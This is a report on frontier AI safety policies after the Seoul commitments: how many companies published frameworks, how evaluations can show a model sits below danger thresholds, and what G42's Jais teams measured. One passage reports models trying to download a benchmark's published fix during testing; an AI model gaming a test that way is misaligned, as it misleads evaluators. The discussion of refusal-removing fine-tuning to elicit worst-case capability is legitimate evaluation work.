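The December 2025 versions of METR's list of policies and its tables of common elements contain enough detail to work out the count for the twenty Seoul signatories. The list includes the twelve policies METR recognises, six companies with no published policy (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), and the separate note on IBM and Samsung.

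Adding IBM and Samsung to the twelve gives fourteen companies that published something in response. This is the most generous count, since neither IBM's document nor Samsung's covers catastrophic misuse.

The usual figure of twelve leaves out IBM and Samsung. Other writers agree on the twelve but treat these two companies differently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour their commitment, which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. Stelling and colleagues name twelve companies that fulfilled it and six that did not, and list IBM and Samsung in neither group. Based on the same two documents, a writer can therefore count the companies as publishers, count them as defaulters, or leave them out.

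If only companies with a capability threshold count, the total falls from twelve to nine, because Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none. METR includes xAI in the nine, but this is open to dispute. xAI's framework refers to "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures". Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds and that the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. They add that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. A rule requiring specific thresholds would exclude xAI and leave eight companies.

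Seven of the nine also commit to elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The exceptions are Magic and xAI. Elicitation is the closest of METR's elements to actual testing, but METR defines it as "intentions" to evaluate models without underestimating them, so the seven companies have only said that they mean to test properly.

A count meant to show what the Seoul summit changed should exclude Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because METR records that all three had released detailed policies before the summit. (Google signed the commitments, and Google DeepMind wrote its framework.) That leaves seventeen signatories.

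| Rule for counting | All 20 signatories | The 17 without an earlier framework | Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42 | Claim the figure can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published something in response | 14 (70%) | 11 (65%) | 4 | The company answered the commitments in public |
| Policy on METR's list | 12 (60%) | 9 (53%) | 2 (Naver, G42) | The company has a published policy that METR recognises as a frontier safety policy |
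| Capability thresholds | 9 (45%) | 6 (35%) | 1 (G42) | The company has said what level of ability would worry it |
| Commitment to elicitation | 7 (35%) | 4 (24%) | 1 (G42) | The company has said it will try to find the most a model can do |

Among the twenty signatories, half of the companies that published something also committed to elicitation. Without the three pioneers, only four of eleven did. Of those four, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest companies in the world, and only G42 is much smaller.

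Removing the pioneers doesn't fully isolate the effect of Seoul. Magic published its policy in July 2024 and signed the commitments only in February 2025, so signing cannot have prompted the policy. Without Magic, the four figures for the remaining sixteen companies are ten, eight, five and four. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had promised the White House in 2023 to test for biological and cyber risks, and might have written frameworks without a summit. G42 did not join the White House pledge, and METR and SaferAI helped it write its framework just before the Paris deadline. It is the strongest single case that the commitments, and the groups that formed around them, spread the idea of capability testing to a new company.

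The choice of element also affects which companies are counted, even when the total stays the same. Nine companies have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and nine say how often they will evaluate models, but the three groups are not identical. Naver is in the second and third groups but not the first. It is in the third because of a three-month schedule that probably applied to none of its own models.

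In METR's tables, six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon has eight, lacking only a commitment to halt development. Naver and Nvidia have five each, and Cohere has four. Three elements appear in every policy: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the document. These are the easiest to promise, and none requires a company to measure what its models can do.

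### What happened to the number twelve

In September 2024, before most of the frameworks existed, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four companies that had one by its own definition, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. It listed another 13 signatories as committed to producing one before the Paris summit. Naver was one of the 13, although it had published its framework in June. Either the definition excluded Naver's framework or the researchers had not come across it. Fifteen months later, METR counted Naver's 2024 framework among its twelve.

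The best-known count appears in the International AI Safety Report, a series of reviews that a large panel of independent experts writes for governments. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, says in a heading that at least 12 companies "have adopted" frameworks, but the sentence below says they had "published or announced" them, over half in 2025. In Rogers's terms, the sentence describes the announcement of a decision, while a reader who sees only the heading may think the practice is already in use. The update also warns that many of the measures are voluntary and that companies have an inconsistent record on earlier voluntary commitments.

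The wording shifted again when Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its *Second key update* (2025), summarised the finding as 12 companies having published their own frameworks in 2025. At most seven of METR's twelve can date from that year, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic in 2024. The department did add that implementation "can be mixed".

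The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) then counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Including updates adds back Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all revised their policies that year, and brings the total to ten. Naver and Magic are still excluded because METR's list shows no update for either. The report may have counted two other companies. More likely, it counted the same 12 as before and was slightly wrong to say that all of them published or updated a framework in 2025.

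None of this is a serious error, and the report is right that such policies had multiplied. But none of these sentences distinguishes G42's thresholds from Cohere's product security. Someone who cites the 2026 report to show that twelve companies test their models for dangerous capabilities would be claiming much more than the report states.

### Grading the documents

Grades can show differences that a simple count cannot. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion is marked from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and a firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance,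 and two more then reviewed all the marks.

The overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. A company that adopted its peers' best existing provisions would score only 51%.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
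| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

G42 came third in SaferAI's assessment, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had earlier given G42 drafting advice, which gave it an advantage even if SaferAI graded scrupulously. G42's lead over Google DeepMind also comes entirely from its governance score. Averaged across the other three categories, Google DeepMind scores about 23% and G42 about 20%. Governance is the easiest part to write well, because AI companies can copy the risk committees and audits that other industries have long used. The whole industry is weakest on risk analysis, which covers thresholds and measurable warning signs, and no company scores above 28% on it.

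Cohere's low score reflects an explicit decision not to cover radiological and nuclear risks, or models that act and copy themselves without human control. The company argued that research on these risks was methodologically immature. Because that argument concerns the state of the evidence, it would apply equally to a much stronger model.

Stelling and colleagues note that they scored what companies wrote and did not observe what they did. A company with strong internal testing but a short public document would score too low, and one that made strong promises but didn't keep them would score too high. Their example of the second problem is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores also don't account for thresholds set so high that no plausible test would reach them. G42's 24% is therefore good evidence that it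 made more specific promises than most of its peers, but no evidence that it tests its models more than Google DeepMind does.

On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project announced grades for how well the sixteen original signatories had kept the Seoul commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. According to The Midas Project, all the thresholds were vague, even those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

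The announcement gives no separate grades for Naver, Samsung, IBM or G42, and it doesn't name the six companies with an F. Ten months later, METR left six of the original signatories off its list: IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The matching number is some evidence that these are the companies with an F, but the two groups may differ.

The count depends heavily on the standard used. METR lists ten of the sixteen original signatories as having published a policy, while The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen had fallen short. Meta and xAI are in both groups because publishing a document was only one part of the promise.

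### Changes since December 2025

By late 2026, parts of the December count were out of date. Fourteen is still a safe minimum for the number of companies that have published something, since publication cannot be undone. The figures for thresholds and elicitation could have risen or fallen, because companies rewrite their policies. Anthropic's entry in the tables and its SaferAI score both apply to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company has since adopted a third edition, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of that edition, ending with 3.4.

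Naver's entry is also out of date. In 2026, the company replaced its 2024 framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which refers to the earlier text as a "Beta". METR counted the beta and SaferAI scored it at 10%, but neither result covers the new version.

Leading developers accounted for most of the activity in 2026. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. It still judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

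In the autumn, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, a further set of voluntary principles that extends safety oversight to outside audits and company boards. The Korean business journalist 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42 were not among them, though the three based outside the United States may simply not have been invited. Still, the newest promises about frontier testing come from a smaller group than the Seoul commitments did, and a count based on them would include none of the four.

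Tolbert and Zucker also found that cities adopted the reform quickly once their state required it, and for AI companies, legal requirements may soon matter more than any pledge. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. For those companies, the number of published frameworks will be even weaker evidence of their motives than it is now. Compliance will be more useful to measure, and the law gives a regulator some reason to do so.

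### What a count of documents is good for

One advantage of counting documents is that anyone can repeat METR's count in an afternoon, and a company on the list of six cannot easily dispute that it has published nothing. Few people outside a company can see its internal practice, so a count of practice has to rely on what companies choose to reveal. Stelling and colleagues give another reason for looking at frameworks alone. Large developers publish many more model cards and research papers than small ones, so crediting all of that material would reward the volume of a company's output. A framework is also a promise about future models, whereas a model card covers one release.

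The main disadvantage is that Samsung's plan to test phone models for toxicity can count as much as Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons. METR reduces this problem by setting Samsung and IBM aside, but Naver and Cohere remain on its list. Companies also get full credit for doing the minimum, because once a company is on the list, adding a threshold or running a test doesn't change the total. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge "can give the illusion that the company is taking significant action", and a headline figure can give the same illusion about a whole industry.

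These objections concern how people use the count. Twelve or fourteen is a reasonable count of the signatories that kept their promise to publish. For capability testing, the better figure is seven companies that "committed" to it, listed by name. The seven include G42 but not Naver, at least based on Naver's 2024 text. Samsung and IBM are also excluded because they adopted something other than capability testing.

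Counts of testing itself are rarer and lower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (July 2025) examined seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. These were the same three that had frameworks before Seoul. The other four were Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. One reviewer complained that even the leaders usually failed to explain how a given test related to the risk it was supposed to measure.

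Meta was the clearest example at that point of how a company's published framework may not match its practice. Its framework included thresholds and a commitment to elicitation, so Meta passes every rule in METR's tables, but the institute found no substantive testing in Meta's public reports. A new count would have to include Meta's later report on its coding model. The institute's seven companies did not include Naver, Samsung, IBM or G42, so the July figure does not show whether any of those four had begun to test.

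## What evidence would show that a model is below a danger threshold?

A claim that a model is below a danger threshold is about what the model can do, so a company needs measurements to support it. The closer the model is to the threshold, the more measurements the company needs. A few inexpensive benchmarks may be enough if the model does badly on all of them. If its scores approach those of more capable models or human experts, the company needs much better evidence, including tests on a version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous questions.

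### METR's two-stage template

METR built this difference into its template for companies behind the frontier. It calls the inexpensive first stage Pre-Frontier Measures and the intensive second stage Frontier Measures. The second stage begins once a model fails one of three conditions. The template leaves the limits blank, and METR describes its drafts as "illustrative only", so each company must choose and defend its own numbers.

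Under the first condition, a general capability threshold, the model must score below every limit the developer sets on several well-known tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The limits should be lower than the best scores from early 2024. METR lists reference scores beside the blanks for these limits, but some are from OpenAI's o1, which came out late that year, so a company that set each limit just under the highest reference score would be too lenient.

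The second condition uses "pre-hazard" thresholds, set well below expert and reference scores on inexpensive tests of skills closer to the danger.

| Test | Task | METR's reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Fix faulty laboratory protocols | Human expert 79%; o1-preview 73.1%; GPT-4o 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | Average expert 38.4%; o1 33%; GPT-4o 20% |
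| eyeballvul | Find security flaws in software | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve recent programming problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The third condition is that the developer must not have trained the model on biological or chemical data, such as genetic sequences, more heavily than is typical for a language model. No benchmark can establish this, so the company has to know what data the model was trained on, which may be difficult if it started from another developer's weights. METR also warns that specialised biological design tools may need checks that the template doesn't cover.

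While all three conditions hold, the developer forecasts when they will stop holding. It estimates how much more computing power would take a model past each limit, using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's scores to the computing power spent on training it. Every three to six months it gives its scores and forecasts to an outside auditor, and it publishes the scores whenever it releases a model. The auditor cannot block anything at this stage. The developer also sends the forecasts to the chief executive, so that the company has time to prepare for the harder tests.

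Once a model reaches a limit, a named person or team informs the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company, and the Frontier Measures apply immediately. Testers must show that the model fails at prerequisites for the dangerous capability. They must try as hard to make it succeed as a malicious actor with the full weights might, if necessary by retraining it to attempt harmful tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities the evidence rules out. If they cannot rule one out, the company must add the matching safeguards or halt development and deployment until it has them.

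The company repeats this evaluation at least every six months, and for any model with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one it evaluated. Before a larger training run, an outside party must approve a written case that the next model will not cross a danger threshold without the right protections.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for METR's reference scores. A company sets its limit on ProtocolQA at 50%, below GPT-4o's 57.4% and far below the experts' 79%. Its model answers 45% of about 100 questions correctly.

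The model passes under the template's wording because 45 is less than 50. But the 100 questions are only a sample of the protocol problems the company might have asked about. The standard error of the score is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100), or about five percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 35% to 55%, so the model's underlying success rate could still be above the limit. To bring the top of the interval down to 50%, the company would need the same success rate on about 380 questions, or a score of 40% or lower on the original 100.

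The testers then review how they ran the test. They had used one plain prompt and no tools, and the model had refused a few questions that sounded dangerous. They rewrite the prompt, let the model reason before it answers, give it a web browser and use a version that doesn't refuse. The model now scores 52% on the same questions.

The model has now crossed the limit, though its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. The Frontier Measures therefore apply, and the company can no longer rely on the inexpensive screen. Crossing the limit doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since it still scores below GPT-4o and 27 points below the experts.

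METR lists GPT-4o's reference score of 57.4% as a consensus result, which means testers ran the model 32 times on each question and scored its most common answer. A company that compares this figure with its own model's single-attempt score may overstate the gap between the two models.

### Comparing a model with one already tested

A company can also avoid choosing a limit by comparing its model with one that somebody has already tested in depth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this relative capability assessment as usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. The new model passes if it is less capable than a model that its developer judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe and it gets the same safeguards. The second option is hard for a company that releases its model's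 weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove many of the safeguards.

The comparison is only fair if testers treat both models alike. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for both, repeating the tests with varied wording, and checking that the test questions did not leak into the training data. Testers also have to find out whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer. Developers often run and score the same benchmark differently, so a company's own score may not be comparable to one published by a rival.

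Suppose the company in the example chose GPT-4o as its reference. The company's model scored 52% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, a gap of about five points. If each model answered a separate sample of 100 questions, the margin of error on that gap would be about 14 points, so the company could not say with confidence which model was better. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would narrow the margin, but the company would have to run GPT-4o on its own.

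Scores can also miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that gains a new modality (a type of input or output, such as images or video) that could help someone doing laboratory work. Such a model may need a thorough assessment even if its general scores are below the frontier.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, includes a stricter version of this comparison. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model for a particular risk, under three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way the harm could occur. The model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on up-to-date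 benchmarks of general ability and the specific risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models and for models whose weights and other necessary information it can obtain. A company behind the frontier would therefore find it harder to use a rival's closed model as a reference than an open one with a full report. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and what it doesn't know about the reference model. G42's rule, which presumes a model safe if it scores below an outside model on public benchmarks, has no such margin in the passages METR reproduces.

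In return, the developer can skip independent outside evaluations for that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office. It must still run its own evaluations and justify the comparison in the report. If the reference model later no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another or carry out everything it had skipped.

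The weak point is the definition of a safe reference model. Such a model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, but one that was on the market before the European Commission published the chapter can qualify without it if there are no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare its model with one that nobody had tested to the Code's standard.

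Many companies behind the frontier will never need this route. The Act presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts who led the drafting expected only about five to fifteen developers to be covered. For everyone else, the Code is useful mainly as a published standard for what makes a comparison with another model convincing.

### Arguing that a model cannot do something

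An inability argument is a case, backed by evidence, that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous task. It addresses that task directly, whereas a relative assessment relies on a conclusion about another model.

Inability arguments belong to a broader group of arguments called safety cases, which British regulators and engineers have used for decades. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and developers should maintain them from the start of a system's development until it goes out of service. A table of benchmark scores supplies only the evidence for a safety case's arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the scope within which the case holds.

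In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) set out how a developer could argue that a model's hacking ability is below a danger threshold. The developer begins with risk models, which are accounts of how someone could use the model to cause unacceptable harm. From these it derives proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the real attack. It then chooses the conditions for testing the model on these tasks and connects the results to the main claim. The template makes each step explicit so that others can challenge it.

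In the invented example, the main claim might be that the model cannot help a novice produce a known pathogen. The company would argue that novices get stuck when experiments fail, that ProtocolQA measures the ability to get them unstuck, that the company's testers brought out the model's best performance, and that the result was still too low to matter. If any of these statements is wrong, a low score doesn't support the main claim. The model's 52% doesn't show that the testers brought out its best performance, because further retraining might raise the score again.

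The Frontier Model Forum calls tests of this sort bottleneck assessments, because they measure a skill that an attack can't succeed without. Developers often use expert performance as the cut-off. If a novice with the model's help still performs well below that level, they treat the novice as still lacking the skill. This assumes that someone with less than expert skill could not do serious harm. If specialists choose the wrong bottleneck, a model could also fail the test and still help an attacker in a way that nobody measured. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail when tested alone, using one for ideas and the other for practical details.

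Developers can rely less on such assumptions by simulating the threat. They ask novices to carry out a safe version of a substantial part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed in each group. This is much slower and more expensive than a question set, and few companies would have reason to do it for a model that does badly on every benchmark.

### How a low score can mislead

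OpenAI tested the limits of gpt-oss-120b unusually thoroughly before releasing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model dangerous. They trained it to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology with a web browser and, separately, in hacking challenges. They wanted to simulate an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

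Their results show how much elicitation matters. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form biology questions, the version of the model meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored above human experts, so a company that had reported the zero as evidence of inability would have been badly wrong.

More effort does not always raise a score. When Wallace and colleagues ran the model many times on two other biology tests and took its most common answer, its scores did not improve. The model also remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on examples made for that purpose. An argument that a model lacks a capability needs evidence like this second result, because the testers had made a serious and well-funded attempt to remove the weakness.

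OpenAI also compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its High threshold, the lower of its two danger levels. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on all the others. On four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models performed about equally well on average. OpenAI published this relative capability assessment, which contributed to its decision to release the weights.

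The comparison with o3 also depended heavily on OpenAI's judgement about o3. If OpenAI had set its threshold too high for o3, comparing a second model with o3 would have repeated the mistake. In Meta's later tests, the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b outscored human experts on virology questions, though that alone doesn't prove OpenAI wrong.

An honest test result can similarly be undermined if a customer retrains the model or the developer gives it new tools. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for frontier developers, a company runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each further round of training, and before it gives the model new tools. The pre-frontier template includes tests during development and before release, but its inexpensive stage has no comparable list of triggers for retesting a model already in use.

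A general benchmark can also underrate a model trained on specialised data, which may be mediocre at general knowledge and mathematics but unusually good at one branch of biology. METR therefore made training data a separate condition. The evidence on how much biological data matters is mixed. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini, which had no such cut, to do better on biology tests, but the two models scored about the same. The researchers suggested that an attacker might not gain much quickly just by adding biology texts. Their finding concerns language models and is weak evidence about tools trained on genetic sequences.

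Some benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly every question correctly and the scores no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. In METR's reference scores, GPT-4o gets 85.7% on MMLU and o1 gets 91.8%. On BioLP-Bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, GPT-4o gets 20% and o1 gets 33%, compared with 38.4% for the average expert. A company that relied on MMLU could conclude that the two models were nearly equal when o1 was much closer to expert performance on laboratory protocols.

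### A number that triggers testing

Magic promised to build dangerous capability tests once a model passes 50% on LiveCodeBench. The company must add the tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests aren't ready, Magic says in the passage reproduced by METR, "we will halt further model development" until they are.

Magic's limit was not especially cautious. It was slightly above METR's reference score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, which was 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from April to June 2024. METR's template would place the limit well below that score. LiveCodeBench measures programming, so it is a sensible early warning for hacking and for automating AI research, two of the dangers Magic listed. It is a poor guide to biological weapons, which Magic also listed as a possible danger, because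 a model with unusual biological skills might never reach the limit.

xAI's early draft framework had numerical limits that worked differently. According to METR, its examples were 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 30% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But xAI planned to use the scores to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. A model could therefore pass by refusing to answer, which makes such a limit useful for checking protections and nearly useless as evidence of inability.

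### Is it worth testing a weak model?

One objection is that testing weaker models wastes effort. Few people can design a good test of biological risk, and their time is better spent on the most capable models. A weak model also adds little danger if anyone can already download a stronger one. The EU Code partly reflects this reasoning. Under the European Commission's text, a developer need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights are public.

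Leading developers also don't test every model in depth. In the policy excerpts collected by METR, Anthropic required further testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Microsoft checks its models for early signs of danger and examines more closely only those that show frontier capabilities.

The objection is right about expensive tests, since it would make no sense for a company to spend millions of dollars retraining a weak chatbot to be dangerous. But each of these exemptions depends on a comparison, and a developer can't know that its model is less capable than a public one without scores for both. The tests in METR's pre-frontier template are mostly automatic question sets and programming problems that don't need a laboratory or a panel of novices.

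A model far below a threshold also needs less testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even a significant measurement error would not suggest that such a model was close to the threshold. If the invented model had scored 25% on ProtocolQA, ordinary prompting and 100 questions would probably have been enough, since no plausible improvement in prompting would double its score. At 45%, the company needed more questions and better elicitation. An inexpensive screen is therefore a good answer to the objection, as long as the company runs it and reports the result. Without the result, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found the model to be far below the threshold or never tested it.

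### What a tested claim contains

A company can write that its model is well below the frontier whether or not it has run any benchmarks. To support a claim with testing, the company names the model and version, the dangerous capability, and the danger threshold. It reports the scores with their margins of error, the human or model scores used for comparison, and how hard the testers tried to get the best performance. It also gives a date and lists the changes that would require a new test, because even a good result can go out of date quickly.

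The EU Code requires much of this in a developer's report to the AI Office. The developer has to explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the results compare with human performance where a human score exists. The European Commission also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would let an official notice that the model had refused tasks rather than failed at them. The public may see only a summary. METR's template calls for less detail, but the scores are public.

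For a company behind the frontier, a tested claim could be short. In a hypothetical example, the company might report that version 3 of its model scored 31% on 100 ProtocolQA questions, with a 95% interval of 22% to 40%, against a limit of 50%. It would also report that testers had removed the model's refusals and given it a browser, that the model was below the company's limits on general ability and hacking, and that its training included no unusual amount of biological or chemical data. Finally, it would commit to repeating the tests after any further training. The claim could still be wrong, but a critic could rerun the questions, dispute the limit or find a better prompt. Critics can't do any of this if the company says only that its model is too weak to worry about.

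## Did the four companies gain the ability to test?

Of the four companies, only G42 announced a tool for testing dangerous capabilities, and there is little public evidence of the tool. All four attack their own models to see whether the models misbehave, but Naver was doing this three years before the Seoul summit, so the pledge deserves less credit for this work than the dates of the frameworks might suggest.

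Outsiders have to infer testing capacity from staff, software, test sets, partners and reported scores. Much of this evidence concerns general safety benchmarks or red teaming, and a company could do both well and still not know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

### G42's X-Risks Leaderboard

When G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, it also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an "open evaluation platform" covering the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard used a Safety Evaluation Suite at Inception, G42's AI subsidiary. G42 presented it as the way to put the framework into practice.

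The idea suited the framework well, because G42's screening rule compares its model with another developer's. A table in which one team had scored both models would have made that comparison much fairer. A public table would also have let outsiders check whether G42 was applying its own rule.

However, G42 named no test, model or score in its announcement, and it didn't explain whether its testers tried to get past refusals. If the leaderboard counted a refusal as a good result, it was really a general safety benchmark about dangerous subjects. The leaderboard also covered chemistry, even though the framework has no chemical threshold, so a high chemistry score would have had no stated consequence.

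Eight months later, G42 did not mention the leaderboard in its transparency report, even in a case study about its contribution to independent AI evaluation. The case study features two other leaderboards. MEDIC, from the G42 health company M42, scores clinical language models on medical reasoning, clinical safety and three other qualities. AraGen scores answers in Arabic on six qualities, including correctness and harmlessness. Neither measures whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. Elsewhere in the report, G42 describes new benchmarks that use misinformation and "security-related prompts", but says this work is still developing.

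Inception's public work also concentrated on Arabic. In March 2025, less than seven weeks after the X-Risks launch, Inception's *Redefining Arabic AI Evaluation* (2025) announced a shared home for AraGen and a test of how well models follow instructions in Arabic. Inception now publishes as Inception42 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where its collections contain four leaderboards, all for Arabic or multilingual models (Inception42, *The 2nd generation of the Jais Large Language Models Family*). The company may still use the safety suite internally, but G42 had promised an open platform, and there is little sign that it maintained one.

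### What the Jais developers measured

Jais is a family of Arabic-centred models that Inception develops with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the American chipmaker Cerebras. Two generations have come out since G42 published its framework, so their documentation is a good place to look for tests.

Jais 2 came out in December 2025. In its announcement, MBZUAI (2025) credited the model with "a comprehensive safety-first framework" but gave no test results. In the technical report, *Jais 2* (2026), which followed in August, Anwar, Freihat and colleagues evaluate the models in twelve areas. These include translation, poetry, cuisine, dream interpretation and general ability in English, but none involves testing for dangerous capabilities.

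The safety chapter is mostly about teaching the model to respond well. The developers gathered 30 public datasets of offensive Arabic and discarded those with poor labels, which left 205,125 examples. They then had a language model explain why each sentence was or wasn't offensive, and removed duplicates and cases where the explanation contradicted the label, leaving 136,393 examples for training. They also wrote training data on 30 types of risk, many of them specific to politics and religion in the Arab world. This work took a lot of regional knowledge and probably made Jais 2 a better product, but it did not measure how much the model could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

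Inception42's model card, *Jais 2 8B Chat*, reports that the smaller Jais 2 model scores 68.88% for harmlessness on AraGen, the highest of the fourteen models compared, and 68.94% for correctness. The two scores differ by no more than 0.7 percentage points for thirteen of the fourteen models, and they are identical for five. A model apparently loses harmlessness points mainly by giving wrong answers, so the harmlessness score adds little information beyond the correctness score.

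The Jais 2 team had some of what it needed for a relative capability assessment. It reports that its 70-billion-parameter model scored 75.47% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 80.73% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. It still needed the same kind of comparison on biology and hacking questions, and a reference model that someone had tested in depth. Automatic question sets would have been a small addition to the twelve areas it already evaluated.

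Testing matters more for the models in *Jais 3* (2026), published in November. The developers trained this family of six models to carry out tasks by operating a computer terminal, searching the web and editing files. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, scored 73.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a Linux terminal, while Jais 2's larger model scored 0.7%. The Jais 3 model's skill in a terminal makes it a sensible candidate for a hacking test.

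The developers' safety tests for Jais 3 include HarmBench, XSTest and AraSafe, which tests for regional risks in Arabic. HarmBench checks whether a model complies with harmful requests, and XSTest checks whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Both therefore measure how readily a model answers. The Jais 3 report's table of contents has no section on biological, chemical or offensive cyber capabilities.

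The other evaluations show that the team can run difficult tests. It gave the models up to two hours for each terminal task and averaged three runs. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it cut off internet access after finding that models tried to download the published fix. It also used three language models to check its Arabic benchmarks and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three judged faulty. A hacking evaluation also needs isolated computers, software that lets a model act, repeated runs and protection against cheating, so a lack of technical skill wouldn't justify not testing, at least for cyber risks.

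Much of that skill may belong to the university, MBZUAI, rather than to G42. The Jais 3 team adapted its models from K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models built, and the evaluation code is in the institute's online repository. MBZUAI did not sign the Seoul commitments. When a signatory's subsidiary develops a model jointly with an organisation that didn't sign, outsiders can't easily tell whose policy applies to the model.

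The developers also released the weights from every stage of training, so anyone can download earlier versions of the model, which a refusal test on the finished model does not cover. The report cites research showing that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Red teaming at Naver, Samsung and IBM

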